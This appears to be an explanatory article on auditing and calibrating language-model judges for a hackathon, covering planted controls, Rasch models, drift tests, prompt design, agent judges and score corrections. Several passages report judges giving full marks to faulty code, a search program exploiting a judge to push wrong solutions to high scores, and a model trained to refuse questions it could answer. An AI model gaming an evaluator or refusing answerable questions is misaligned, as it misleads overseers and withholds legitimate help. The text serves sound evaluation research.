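A planted control is a submission that the organisers write or alter themselves, so they know roughly what score it deserves before the judge grades it. Controls need no human panel, and can catch a judge that rewards the wrong things. The hackathon could use five:

| Control | At the hackathon | A high score suggests that the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | An empty description | gives points for nothing |
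| Restated task | The contest's instructions, reworded as a project | rewards relevant vocabulary |
| Another task | A strong entry from a different contest | rewards polish without checking relevance |
| Key part removed | Chorus without its code, video and trial results | gives little weight to evidence |
| Good work | Chorus, complete | can recognise good work |

A sound judge should put the first three at or near the bottom, the complete Chorus near the top, and the stripped version clearly below the complete one. How far the score should drop depends on the rubric. If execution counts for half the marks and nothing in the stripped version shows it, a drop of half a point is too small.

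Zubaer and colleagues included three of these controls for each case in their German law exam benchmark. The reference solutions scored 100, while the solutions to a different case and the repeated facts scored 0. The wrong-case solutions were expert legal texts with the right structure and many citations, so judges that rewarded only style would have given them high scores.

But this test was easy because the judges had the correct solution and could spot an answer to another case without any legal judgment. The researchers also point out that the controls check only the two ends of the scale and don't show whether the scores in between are right. They had Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than any of the three judges, grade 21 of the essays. It ranked them much as the panel did (correlation 0.85), but its scores rose by only 0.56 points for each one-point rise in the panel's. The two agreed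 closely on weak essays and less on better ones, apparently because the panel deducted fewer points for invented laws and reversed conclusions. No human has graded these essays, so the difference may only mean that Claude is stricter. Unlike a blank page, a control answer with its key part removed would test these middle scores.

The controls must include good work, because a judge that fails everything gives a blank submission the right score. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports an extreme case from a university computer-science exam. Adding a single strict instruction to the prompt led Llama 3.1 8B to give zero to 98% of students and Mistral Small 24B to give zero to 76%. Both models would look accurate if the only controls were blank or off-topic answers. An instruction that only told the models to be harsh changed their scores by at most 2.4 points.

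Planting more than one kind of off-topic text is also useful. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated scoring system with off-topic answers that showed the qualities the rubric rewards and with others that did not. The researchers expected the first kind to score higher. At the hackathon, a well-argued plan for a bakery would be a harder test than a random page of text.

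The study of the dental hygiene coach contained an accidental control. The coach failed to stop at the end of 35 answers, and nearly all of them ran on into repeated, unrelated or invented text until they hit the length limit. All five judges gave these answers lower scores for following instructions than they gave the other 365 answers from the same versions of the coach. On other criteria, some judges barely reacted:

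| Judge and criterion (0 to 1) | Cut-off answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2, correctness | 0.936 | 0.935 |
| Granite 4.2, relevance | 0.979 | 0.992 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, completeness | 0.807 | 0.781 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, relevance | 0.479 | 0.988 |

Organisers should check a control's score on each criterion as well as its total. The comparison between the cut-off answers and the others isn't exact, because the cut-off answers responded to different questions and may have been better or worse even before the stray text began. Organisers can avoid this problem by planting the same answer with and without the damage.

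### Identical answers and blank inputs

A simple way to test a judge that compares two submissions is to give it two copies of the same text. Neither is better, so the judge should call a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) names the failure to do so after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

In one test, three small models each judged 40 pairs of identical real texts, 40 pairs of empty inputs and 40 pairs containing only spaces. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 blank trials but in none of the 40 trials with real text. Pooling the results would give a false preference rate of 67% and hide the fact that the model failed only on blank inputs. The 80 blank trials are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they repeated just two prompts 40 times each. An organiser can avoid the problem by using ordinary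 code to reject blank entries before they reach the judge.

A judge can pass the test with identical real texts and still favour one position. Llama could recognise an exact copy. The researchers also gave it 60 pairs of texts that were worded differently but met the same number of requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. In 58 pairs, it chose the text in the same position both times instead of treating the two as equal.

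Usami and colleagues add that an identical-text test needs a matching test with a real difference in quality, because a judge that always calls a tie would pass the first one. They ran both on 102 items with two models, Qwen2.5 32B from the first test and Qwen3.6 35B, under a neutral prompt and a stricter one that made the models slower to name a winner:

| Judge and prompt | False preferences between identical answers | Picked the better answer |
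|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |

The strict prompt made Qwen2.5 miss many real differences, mostly by calling ties. It tied 67 of 204 comparisons under the strict prompt and only 1 under the neutral one. A test with only identical answers would not reveal this, because all four rows look perfect on it.

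A good overall result can also hide a weak area. In a later test on 485 items, another Qwen model showed no false preferences and, under the strict prompt, picked the better answer in 80% of comparisons. On items about following precise instructions, the figure was 38%. (The "better" answer is the one that the benchmark labels as better, so some of these disagreements may be errors in the labels.)

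### Separating severity from quality

Comparing average scores shows which judges are harsher or more lenient when they all score the same projects. When each judge sees only a few of the projects, as at HackMIT, a judge whose scores average 4 may be harsh or may have had a weak batch.

Many-facet Rasch measurement, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates both things at once. It describes the odds that a grader gives a project one score rather than the score just below it:

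log (odds of k rather than k − 1) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for k

Suppose the right-hand side is 1 when a grader with a severity of zero chooses between a 7 and a 6. The odds of a 7 are then 2.7 to 1. For a grader with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the odds are even. For a grader with a severity of 2, the odds are 2.7 to 1 against a 7.

A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. This works only if the graders score some of the same projects. If two graders scored Chorus and a few other projects, the gap between their scores on those projects shows who is harsher, and the method can adjust the scores for projects that only one of them graded. The method adds less when every judge grades everything. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, it ranked the judges by severity in the same order as their plain averages did.

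The method also needs a zero point for severity. If the organisers fit it to language-model judges alone, it misses any leniency those judges all share, as in the merchant study. The essay audit avoided this by setting the severity of the human scores to zero.

The thresholds should rise in order, since each higher score should be harder to reach than the one below it. Averages can't show whether they do. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used nine language models to rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so the models were not using the five possible answers as an orderly scale. Yet the models agreed well with one another on most questions, including the one about violence. The fault may lie partly in the questions, since the survey's creators had already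 reduced these three to two possible answers each for human raters.

The method also predicts each score, and large gaps between predicted and actual scores show where judges have trouble. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compares these gaps for 17 small open models and eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. The models and the humans mostly had trouble with different cases (correlation 0.15). On factual consistency, 75% of the summaries counted as hard for the models and 51% for the humans. Organisers with limited time from human raters could use it on the criteria where the judge's gaps are largest.

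Standard Rasch measurement assumes that all graders are equally consistent, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains. In terms of the straight-line model, each judge has its own severity, but all judges' scores must respond equally to quality. A judge that compresses its scores will therefore fit badly, and its estimated severity will be right only on average. Even the more flexible versions usually assume that a grader's severity stays constant during grading, which would be wrong for a judge whose marks drift upwards during a long chat. The slope test on an anchor set is therefore still necessary.

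### Noticing when the judge changes

An audit applies only to the version of the judge that the organisers tested. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested a simple way to detect the shifts in average score that new versions bring. The old and new versions score the same m essays, and the difference d between the two scores for each essay goes into a standard test:

t = mean of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √m)

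A result above about 2 or below about −2 is a sign that the judge has become more generous or harsher. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four version changes that shifted scores by 45 points or more. Detecting the 19-point shift between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 took about 100 essays. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time.

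Detecting the smallest shift takes more essays because the differences vary from essay to essay, with standard deviations of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47 points, the average of 20 differences has a standard error of about 10.5, so a shift of 19 gives a t of 1.8 on average. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 and t rises to about 4.

For a 90% chance of catching a shift, a rough rule is

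m = 10.5 × (standard deviation of d ÷ smallest shift that matters)²

If the score differences between two versions of the hackathon judge have a standard deviation of 1 point, the organisers need about 42 projects to detect an average shift of half a point or more.

These projects don't need human scores for this test, because it compares the judge only with its earlier version. They would need human scores to find out which version is closer to the panel. The organisers should save the old version's scores early, since a provider may withdraw it without much notice, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay audit.

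## Changing what the judge is asked and shown

If an audit shows that the hackathon judge approves too many broken apps, the organisers can reword its prompt or give it more information. Some changes only move the judge's threshold, which is how good an app must seem to be approved. Others improve its discrimination, or ability to tell working apps from broken ones.

Two rates show which kind of change has happened. The hit rate is the share of working apps that the judge approves (its true positive rate). The false-alarm rate is the share of broken apps that it approves (1 minus its true negative rate). Suppose the judge forms an impression of each app on a ten-point scale. Working apps average 7 and broken ones average 5, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The organisers could raise the pass mark, or they could show the judge the code, which might make its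 impressions less noisy:

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves anything above 5 | 84% | 50% |
| Approves anything above 7 | 50% | 16% |
| Approves anything above 6, with a standard deviation of 1 | 84% | 16% |

Raising the pass mark removes two-thirds of the false alarms, but it also loses 40% of the hits. A standard measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), stays the same when only the threshold moves:

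d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The first two judges have a d′ of 1, and the third has a d′ of 2.

The organisers may still need a higher threshold. Wrongly approving an app wastes only a few minutes if the panel will try out every approved app, but it does much more harm if the judge awards a prize on its own.

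### Telling the judge to be strict

The easiest change is to add a sentence asking the judge for harsher marks. Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, on a University of Idaho site, describes a small test of this. Four language models had classified the sentiment of 400 texts and explained their answers, and GPT-OSS 120B scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Its prompt asked for "very critical" evaluations, yet most of the average scores were above 4.

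Overton then added three lines telling the judge to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", reminding it to respond as a harsh critic, and asking it to check at the end that it had been harsh. The average score across the nine criteria fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on whose explanations the judge was scoring. Relevance scores hardly moved from 5. The largest change was in the coherence score for GPT-OSS's own explanations, which fell from 4.86 to 3.63.

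The harsh prompt also spread the scores out more. GPT-OSS's explanations went from level with the best to last, below those of Gemma 3, which Overton had included as a weak performer on the sentiment task. But nobody had scored the explanations by hand, so the wider spread doesn't show that the judge got better at separating good explanations from bad ones, and the new ranking could be more or less accurate than the old one.

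Usami and colleagues knew the right answers in their test, so they could measure how often a strict prompt makes a judge miss real differences. When Qwen2.5 32B compared texts that were worded differently but met the same number of requirements, it wrongly named a winner in 25.8% of comparisons under a neutral prompt and in none under a strict prompt. When one text met a single extra requirement, the judge picked that text 94% of the time under the neutral prompt but only 50% of the time under the strict one, where it called the rest ties.

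A change of threshold alone could produce this result. On a bell-curve model, a threshold high enough to cut hits from 94% to 50% would also cut false preferences from 25.8% to about 1%, so a small test could easily find none. Usami and colleagues agree that the result looks like a more cautious threshold, but they had too little data to show that discrimination stayed the same.

A strict threshold can also reject some kinds of good work far more often than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, set exact thresholds for judges that estimate the probability that a short factual answer is correct. At the default of 0.5, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the answers from two small models, many of them wrong. The researchers then raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 35% of answers. The judge that had accepted 70% to 80% now had a threshold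 above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had rated 0.96.

At the strict threshold, the judges accepted 54% to 92% of the correct answers about present-day capitals but only 13% to 45% of those about the capitals of former states. A majority vote of five judges did not fix this, because the judges rejected the same answers.

The damage grew when Yue and Vance used the verdicts to train the small models to answer or say "I don't know". Llama 3.1 8B ended up refusing questions about 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, depending on the judge. Its accuracy and overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. At the hackathon, a judge that is slightly less sure about hardware projects could reject nearly all of them once the organisers raise the threshold. The organisers should therefore check the hit rate separately for each type of project.

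### Twenty-seven prompts for the same essays

The UK university study tested more than strictness. Corsi and colleagues built 27 prompts by combining three versions of each of three parts:

| Part of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Rubric | None; short descriptions of the grade boundaries; the university's full rubric |
| Expected marks | Nothing; the usual share of assignments in each grade band; the same shares plus an instruction not to bunch marks in the middle |
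| Method | One overall mark; a mark for each criterion; a degree class first and then a mark within it |

Each model marked the same assignments with all 27 prompts, and 146 assignments had a complete set of marks. Three of the additions changed the average absolute error as follows, where a plus sign means that the marks got worse:

| Addition to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
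|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | No clear change | +1.26 | No clear change |
| Usual share of each grade band | −0.46 | −0.48 | No clear change |
| Instruction not to bunch marks | +0.21 | No clear change | No clear change |

The instruction not to bunch marks improved none of the models, although GPT's most accurate prompt did include it. The instruction also lowered Claude's marks by another 0.32 points and GPT's by 0.22, when both were already too low on average. The lack of improvement might be expected, because the instruction contains no information about which assignments deserve a very high or very low mark. The study reports each prompt's error but not its slope, so the instruction may have changed the bunching a little in ways the error doesn't show.

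The marking method affected accuracy for two of the models. Claude was most accurate when it chose a degree class first, and Gemini when it marked each criterion. Gemini was also the most sensitive to the prompt overall. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, compared with 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT.

No prompt was best for every model, or for one model at every university. Gemini's best prompt overall had no rubric, but its best prompt for Cambridge included the full one. The Cambridge result came from only 27 assignments, so it may be luck. Picking the best of 27 prompts on a few dozen essays partly rewards luck, so the winner needs to be tested on new essays. Trying 27 prompts on 153 assignments also takes 4,131 calls per model. Even with the winning prompts, the marks were still heavily compressed.

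### Scales and rubrics

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether the range of the scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on each of three scales. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one group is more lenient:

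| Scale | Agreement between humans and models |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but not on every benchmark. For open-ended answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale (0.570, compared with 0.517 on the 0-to-5 scale). For judgments of how similar two sentences are, it was highest on the 0-to-100 scale. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Agreement depended far more on the kind of task than on the scale. With the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity and only about 0.5 to 0.6 for three of the other benchmarks.

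Li and colleagues also allowed fractional scores such as 3.7. A short scale that permits only whole numbers can produce many ties, so organisers who choose 0 to 5 because of this study should allow fractions.

The RAND tests favoured a single rubric in one prompt, which Dev and colleagues found reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Software that searched for a better prompt often did worse, partly because it fitted the prompt too closely to the synthetic examples used in the search. Turning the rubric into a list of items sometimes helped small models or tasks with many criteria, but had no general advantage.

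Scoring each criterion in its own call did consistently worse in the RAND tests, but it has helped in some other work. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), four judges scored school essays both with one overall score and with a separate call for each trait. Separate calls brought all four closer to the human scores, but weighted kappa rose by 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 70B. On summaries, separate calls made both GPT judges worse, and GPT-4o mini's kappa fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

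The results may differ because an essay's overall quality is close to the sum of its traits, while a single false statement can ruin an otherwise well-written summary. Neither study tests this. Separate calls also cost more, since grading 200 projects on five criteria takes 1,000 calls. A judge that scores each criterion separately can also contradict itself, as the counselling judges did.

### Comparing submissions in pairs

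A judge that is equally lenient to two projects adds the same number to both scores. In the straight-line model, without noise, that number disappears from the difference between them:

(a + bQ₁) − (a + bQ₂) = b(Q₁ − Q₂)

Comparing projects in pairs therefore removes shared leniency, and it can separate projects that would otherwise tie. But a ranking doesn't show whether any project is good enough. The organisers can partly fix this by adding a project that the panel placed exactly at the pass mark and comparing every other project with it. A single project is an unreliable standard, so several would be better, though each would require about 200 extra comparisons.

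Showing each pair in both orders can sometimes replace a strict prompt and miss fewer real differences. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5 32B never preferred the same text in both orders when two texts were equally good. In 21 of the 60 pairs it named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other, and in 5 it chose the text in the same position both times. Counting a win only when the same text won twice would have removed all of these false preferences. The judge missed only 6% of the one-requirement differences in single comparisons, so this rule would have kept at least 88% of them, while the strict prompt kept 50% per comparison.

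This doubles the number of calls, to 39,800 for all pairs of 200 projects, and it doesn't work for every judge. The smaller Qwen2.5 14B preferred the same text in both orders in 27 of the 60 equal pairs, so the rule would still have given nearly half of them a false winner.

### Giving the judge something to check against

Evidence can improve discrimination, which instructions alone rarely seem to do. But the judge needs the right evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested a judge on sentences from news summaries, some of which contained errors. The judge saw the summary alone, or together with the original article, a correct summary by a human writer, or both. In the table, a hit is a correct sentence that the judge accepted:

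| Shown with the summary | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Human-written summary | 15% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Article | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Article and human-written summary | 30% | 7% | 1.0 |

Showing the judge the article more than doubled d′, but adding the human-written summary undid more than half of that gain. The paper suggests that the judge compared the two summaries because this is easier than searching the article, and that it rejected true sentences the human writer had left out. Giving the judge a reference answer is safer when only one answer is correct.

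Irrelevant evidence can also do harm. In a test on longer answers, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to a different question. But the judge didn't need to see all of the right source. With only the most relevant 11%, it found 98% of the errors it had found with the whole source.

When nobody has a reference answer, the judge can write its own before it sees the submission. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this on small programming tasks. A search program repeatedly asked one model for solutions and kept those with the highest scores. Half of the score came from a set of tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate set of hidden tests showed which solutions were really correct:

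| Task | High-scoring but wrong, ordinary judge (of 96) | High-scoring but wrong, judge solves the task first (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging time intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Each cell gives one figure for each of two runs. On the first task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line in a solution, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. The judge's own solution to this task was correct, so comparing submissions with it removed the problem. Its solution to the second task was wrong, and the search then favoured programs with the same mistake. A strict mode that turned the judge's score into a pass or fail did not prevent wrong solutions from scoring highly.

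Organisers can check in advance whether this method is safe. Gozel asked each judge to solve every task three times and ran the hidden tests on its answers, which cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts and Haiku solved it every time, but neither solved the duration task. Haiku was also much harder to fool, with only 4 wrong solutions of 96 scoring highly under ordinary judging. The evidence is narrow because only the interval and duration tasks, out of four, produced wrong high scores. The method also can't grade a whole hackathon project, because a judge's own meal-planning app would be just one of many good ones.

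### Quotations, findings and grades worked out by rule

A judge can also be required to support each part of its grade. Hong and colleagues built a system called RULERS that does this in three steps. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which the system locks so that every submission faces the same questions. The judge then marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and points to evidence in the text. Ordinary code checks that the evidence meets a rule for that type of item, and works out the score for each trait:

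share of points = sum of the marks ÷ (2 × number of items)

Suppose five items cover Pantry's technical execution and the judge marks them 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The share is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. That converts to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, which the code rounds to 3. The last step adjusts the scores to match human marking, using 200 examples that people have scored.

On school essays, RULERS reached a weighted kappa of 0.68 to 0.72, while the same four models reached 0.20 to 0.48 when they gave only an overall score. Some of this gain comes from an adjustment based on 200 human-scored examples, which the simpler method didn't have, although Hong and colleagues report that further tests ruled out the adjustment as the only cause. On summaries, however, Llama 3.1 8B did better with a simpler checklist than with RULERS. RULERS uses more text per submission than asking for a single overall score, but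 less than making a separate call for each trait.

Checking a quotation proves that the words are in the submission, not that they are true. "The app works" is an accurate quotation from Pantry's description, so a judge could cite it as evidence for technical execution and pass the check. To prevent this, the organisers would have to require evidence of execution from the code or a demonstration.

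Requiring the judge to support its criticism with evidence also helps somewhat. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer when the source's sentences were numbered and the judge had to cite one for each complaint.

Computing grades from a list of findings would fix the problem that Liu and colleagues found, where an auditor flagged critical faults but still gave middling scores, because code can apply the rubric's limits every time. This takes almost no computation, but a fault missing from the list can't lower the grade. The auditor found all 23 of the claims that went far beyond their evidence, but only 5 of the 23 planted experiments that supported no claim in the package. Liu and colleagues explain that it started from the claims and looked for their evidence, so it never listed the experiments that no claim mentioned.

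The opposite risk is that the auditor reports faults that aren't there, since a rule would automatically turn a mistaken "critical" label into a low grade. The study counted how many planted faults the auditor caught but not how many of its other complaints were wrong, so an auditor that complained about everything would have scored perfectly.

### Opening the files and running the program

For a hackathon, the most useful evidence is usually the project itself. The system that Devfolio used on entries to the Push to Prod hackathon works in four stages:

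1. A language-model agent reads the team's description, then searches and reads the files in the code repository, checking one claim at a time.
2. It writes a report that lists where the description and the code disagree, with the file and line number for each point.
3. A cheaper model turns the report into a score from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Ordinary code rejects missing or duplicate criteria and calculates the weighted total.
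4. Human evaluators read the report and decide who wins.

In one of Devfolio's examples, a composite of several real entries, a team claimed to keep each customer's data separate. Its code only checked that a user had logged in, and it saved data through an account that bypassed the protections. The system cut the score for technical execution from 8 to 5. An evaluator who doubts a cut like this can open the cited line and check it in less than a minute.

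The agent that Devfolio describes doesn't run the program, so it would be better at checking who trained Pantry's recognition model than whether the app works. The company says the agent may also look in the wrong place or stop too early, and can still overrate code that looks impressive but does very little. Runs can time out or crash before the report is complete, and each one costs more than a single grading call.

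Devfolio also notes that a blank project description gives the agent less to disprove. If scores fall only when the agent disproves a claim, a team can protect its score by claiming little. The rubric therefore has to give credit for what the agent finds in the code, not just for avoiding false claims.

All of this is the company's own account, and it includes no error rates, prices or comparison with the human panel's scores. Zhuge and colleagues, who proposed the method, ran the best-known test of a judge that inspects work. Their agent judge could check, for example, whether code compiled and met each of the user's requirements. According to the review *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), the agent judge disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time in one comparison, while a judge that saw just the final output disagreed 31% of the time.

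That is a large improvement, but the method's own developers reported it, and they tested only coding tasks with definite requirements. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges of this kind on three common benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges. These benchmarks mostly measure which answers people prefer, which a judge may be able to assess without opening any files. The survey therefore calls for tests of how reliably such judges find evidence, and it lists cost, reliability and safety among the unsolved problems.

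Running a program gives stronger evidence than reading it. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) compared three ways of grading code that agents had written to reproduce research on language models. Unit tests, which run code and check its output, were the most accurate, followed by human evaluators and then a language-model judge with a reference solution. The judge tended to look for similarity to the reference, so it could fail correct code that took a different approach.

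Tests can still miss faults. In Gozel's interval task, all the wrong solutions that scored highly had passed the visible tests, because no test input made the faulty program give a different result from a correct one. Writing tests is also practical when 200 students solve the same problem, but much harder when 200 teams build different apps.

Running code is also slow. Liu and colleagues expect their structural checks to take seconds and the auditor's review to take minutes, while rerunning a paper's experiments takes hours or days, even at a reduced scale. Their design hides the reported results from the agent that reruns the experiments so that it can't copy them. A hackathon would need a similar precaution, along with an isolated computer for running strangers' code. The organisers could save money by having an agent read all 200 repositories and running only the finalists' apps, but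 a good project that the agent misjudged in the first round would never be run.

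## Correcting the scores afterwards

The organisers can also correct the judge's scores afterwards, without changing the judge. This takes little work, but the correction can use only the information in the judge's output and a few human scores.

### Averaging over the possible scores

The organisers can break some ties by using all of a judge's probabilities instead of only its most probable score. The probability-weighted mean is:

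score = Σ k × P(k)

Here k is each score on the scale and P(k) is the probability that the model gives it. For Pantry in the earlier example, the formula gives 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.8. The rival project gets 6.2, so the two are no longer tied.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured the gain on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. A tie counted as half right:

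| Judge | Writes reasons first? | Accuracy, most probable score | Accuracy, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |

The mean did better in 92 of the study's 120 comparisons. Using the mean helps less when the judge writes its reasons first, because the model then puts nearly all the probability on the score those reasons support. Lengthening the scale is not a substitute for using the mean. When the scale grew from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often (20% of pairs instead of 17%), while its means, rounded to whole numbers, tied in only 3%.

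Girrbach and colleagues found gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy, but not for every judge. Qwen3 14B's probabilities were a poor guide to quality, and Prometheus failed because it didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number. For these judges, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity worked better, but this requires access to the model's internals. Organisers who can't see the probabilities can approximate the mean by running the judge many times with some randomness and averaging the scores.

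The mean does nothing about leniency. Pantry's 5.8 is still almost 4 points above the panel's 2.

### Subtracting an offset or fitting a line

To correct leniency, the organisers need an anchor set. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average error on the anchors from every score:

corrected score = J − average of (J − Q)

In the audit of ten projects, the average error was 1.5 points, so a 6 becomes a 4.5. A straight line can also correct some of the compression:

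corrected score = mean Q + d × (J − mean J)

The slope d that gives the smallest squared error is Σ (J − mean J)(Q − mean Q) ÷ Σ (J − mean J)². For the ten projects this is 13 ÷ 6.5 = 2, and the corrected score is 5 + 2 × (J − 6.5):

| Judge's score | Projects, with the panel's score | After the offset | After the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A (3) | 3.5 | 2 |
| 6 | Pantry (2), B (3), C (4), E (5) | 4.5 | 4 |
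| 7 | D (5), F (6), G (7), Chorus (7) | 5.5 | 6 |
| 8 | H (8) | 6.5 | 8 |

The root-mean-square error falls from 2.0 points to 1.3 with the offset and 1.0 with the line. Testing a correction on the same projects used to produce it makes it look more accurate than it is. The offset also lowers the scores of the three strongest projects by 1.5 points, although the judge had scored them exactly right. Neither correction can separate Pantry from E, because the judge gave both a 6.

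*LLM Judges as Raters* tested these corrections on Brazilian essays that were not used to set them. With 100 anchor essays, the twelve judges' average error fell from 191 points out of 1,000 to 160 with an offset and 154 with a line. The difference between the two corrections could be due to chance. Most of the error remained because the judges and the human markers disagreed about which essays were better.

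At the 600-point pass mark, the offset cut the share of essays that Nova Lite failed but human markers passed from 56% to 10%. But the share that it passed and the markers failed rose from 1% to 16%, so Nova Lite and the markers still disagreed on 26% of the essays. The audit concludes that none of its judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted. Some of the 26% may be the markers' mistakes, since human scores also contain errors.

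A judge may also need a different offset for each criterion. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays. On one collection of English learners' essays, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored cohesion 0.12 points too low on a five-point scale and grammar 1.04 points too low. Raising both by the average error would make the cohesion scores too generous and leave the grammar scores too harsh.

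### Why stretching the scores doesn't improve the ranking

Multiplying every score by the same number scales the noise as much as the differences in quality. In the earlier example, the judge with b = 0.3 scored two projects, one worth 5 and the other 7, an expected 0.6 points apart, with an error of about 0.85 in the difference. Dividing its scores by 0.3 restores the 2-point gap but also increases the error to 2.8 points, so the judge still puts the two projects in the wrong order 24% of the time.

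Stretching can even make the scores less accurate. There are two natural choices for the slope. The line above minimises the error, and its slope equals r × (SD of Q ÷ SD of J). Leaving out the r makes the corrected scores as spread out as the human ones. The resulting errors are:

least-error line: SD of Q × √(1 − r²)

matching the spread: SD of Q × √(2 × (1 − r))

In the essay audit, the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and their correlation with the model's scores was typically about 0.52. From these figures, the expected error is 154 points for a fitted line and 176 for stretching the model's scores to match the human spread. The audit measured 154 for its line and 178 for a method that matched the whole distribution of human scores. It attributes the 178 to overfitting, but stretching alone would account for nearly all of it.

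Corsi and colleagues found the same conflict in the UK marks. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced its average absolute error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Matching the human spread required stretching the models' combined marks by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university. The same kind of stretch raised Claude's error to 7.6 points. Weighted kappa, which is higher when the spread is realistic, rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the offset and to 0.49 with the stretch. An evaluator who reports only kappa would therefore choose the stretch, despite its larger average error.

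The least-error line has a drawback too, since it leaves the corrected scores bunched. With a correlation of 0.52, they have about half the spread of the human scores, so few projects would get a very high or very low score. Both lines pick the same winner, because they keep the projects in the judge's order.

### Correcting the share of accepted work

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the organisers can correct the share of apps that it accepts. With TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate, the straight-line model of such a judge is:

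accepted share = (TPR + TNR − 1) × true share + (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (accepted share + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect.

The judge with rates of 96% and 25% accepted 83.4% of the weak pool. The formula gives (0.834 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.084 ÷ 0.21 = 0.40, which is the correct share of working apps. This estimate describes the pool as a whole but doesn't show which apps work, so it can't be used to choose finalists.

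The correction is fragile because it divides by 0.21, which multiplies any error in the accepted share by 4.8. If the judge happens to accept 85.4% of projects instead of 83.4%, the estimate rises from 40% to 50%. With 200 projects, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 12 percentage points, even if the organisers know both rates exactly.

They won't know the rates exactly, and that matters more. If the true negative rate is actually 25% but the anchors give an estimate of 30%, the corrected share is 52%. With an estimate of 20%, the corrected share is 21%, and with 15% it is negative.

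The correction magnifies errors much less when the judge is more accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a true positive rate of 87.1% and a true negative rate of 96.8% when sorting pairs of review items into similar and not similar. The denominator is then 0.84, so the correction multiplies errors by only 1.2.

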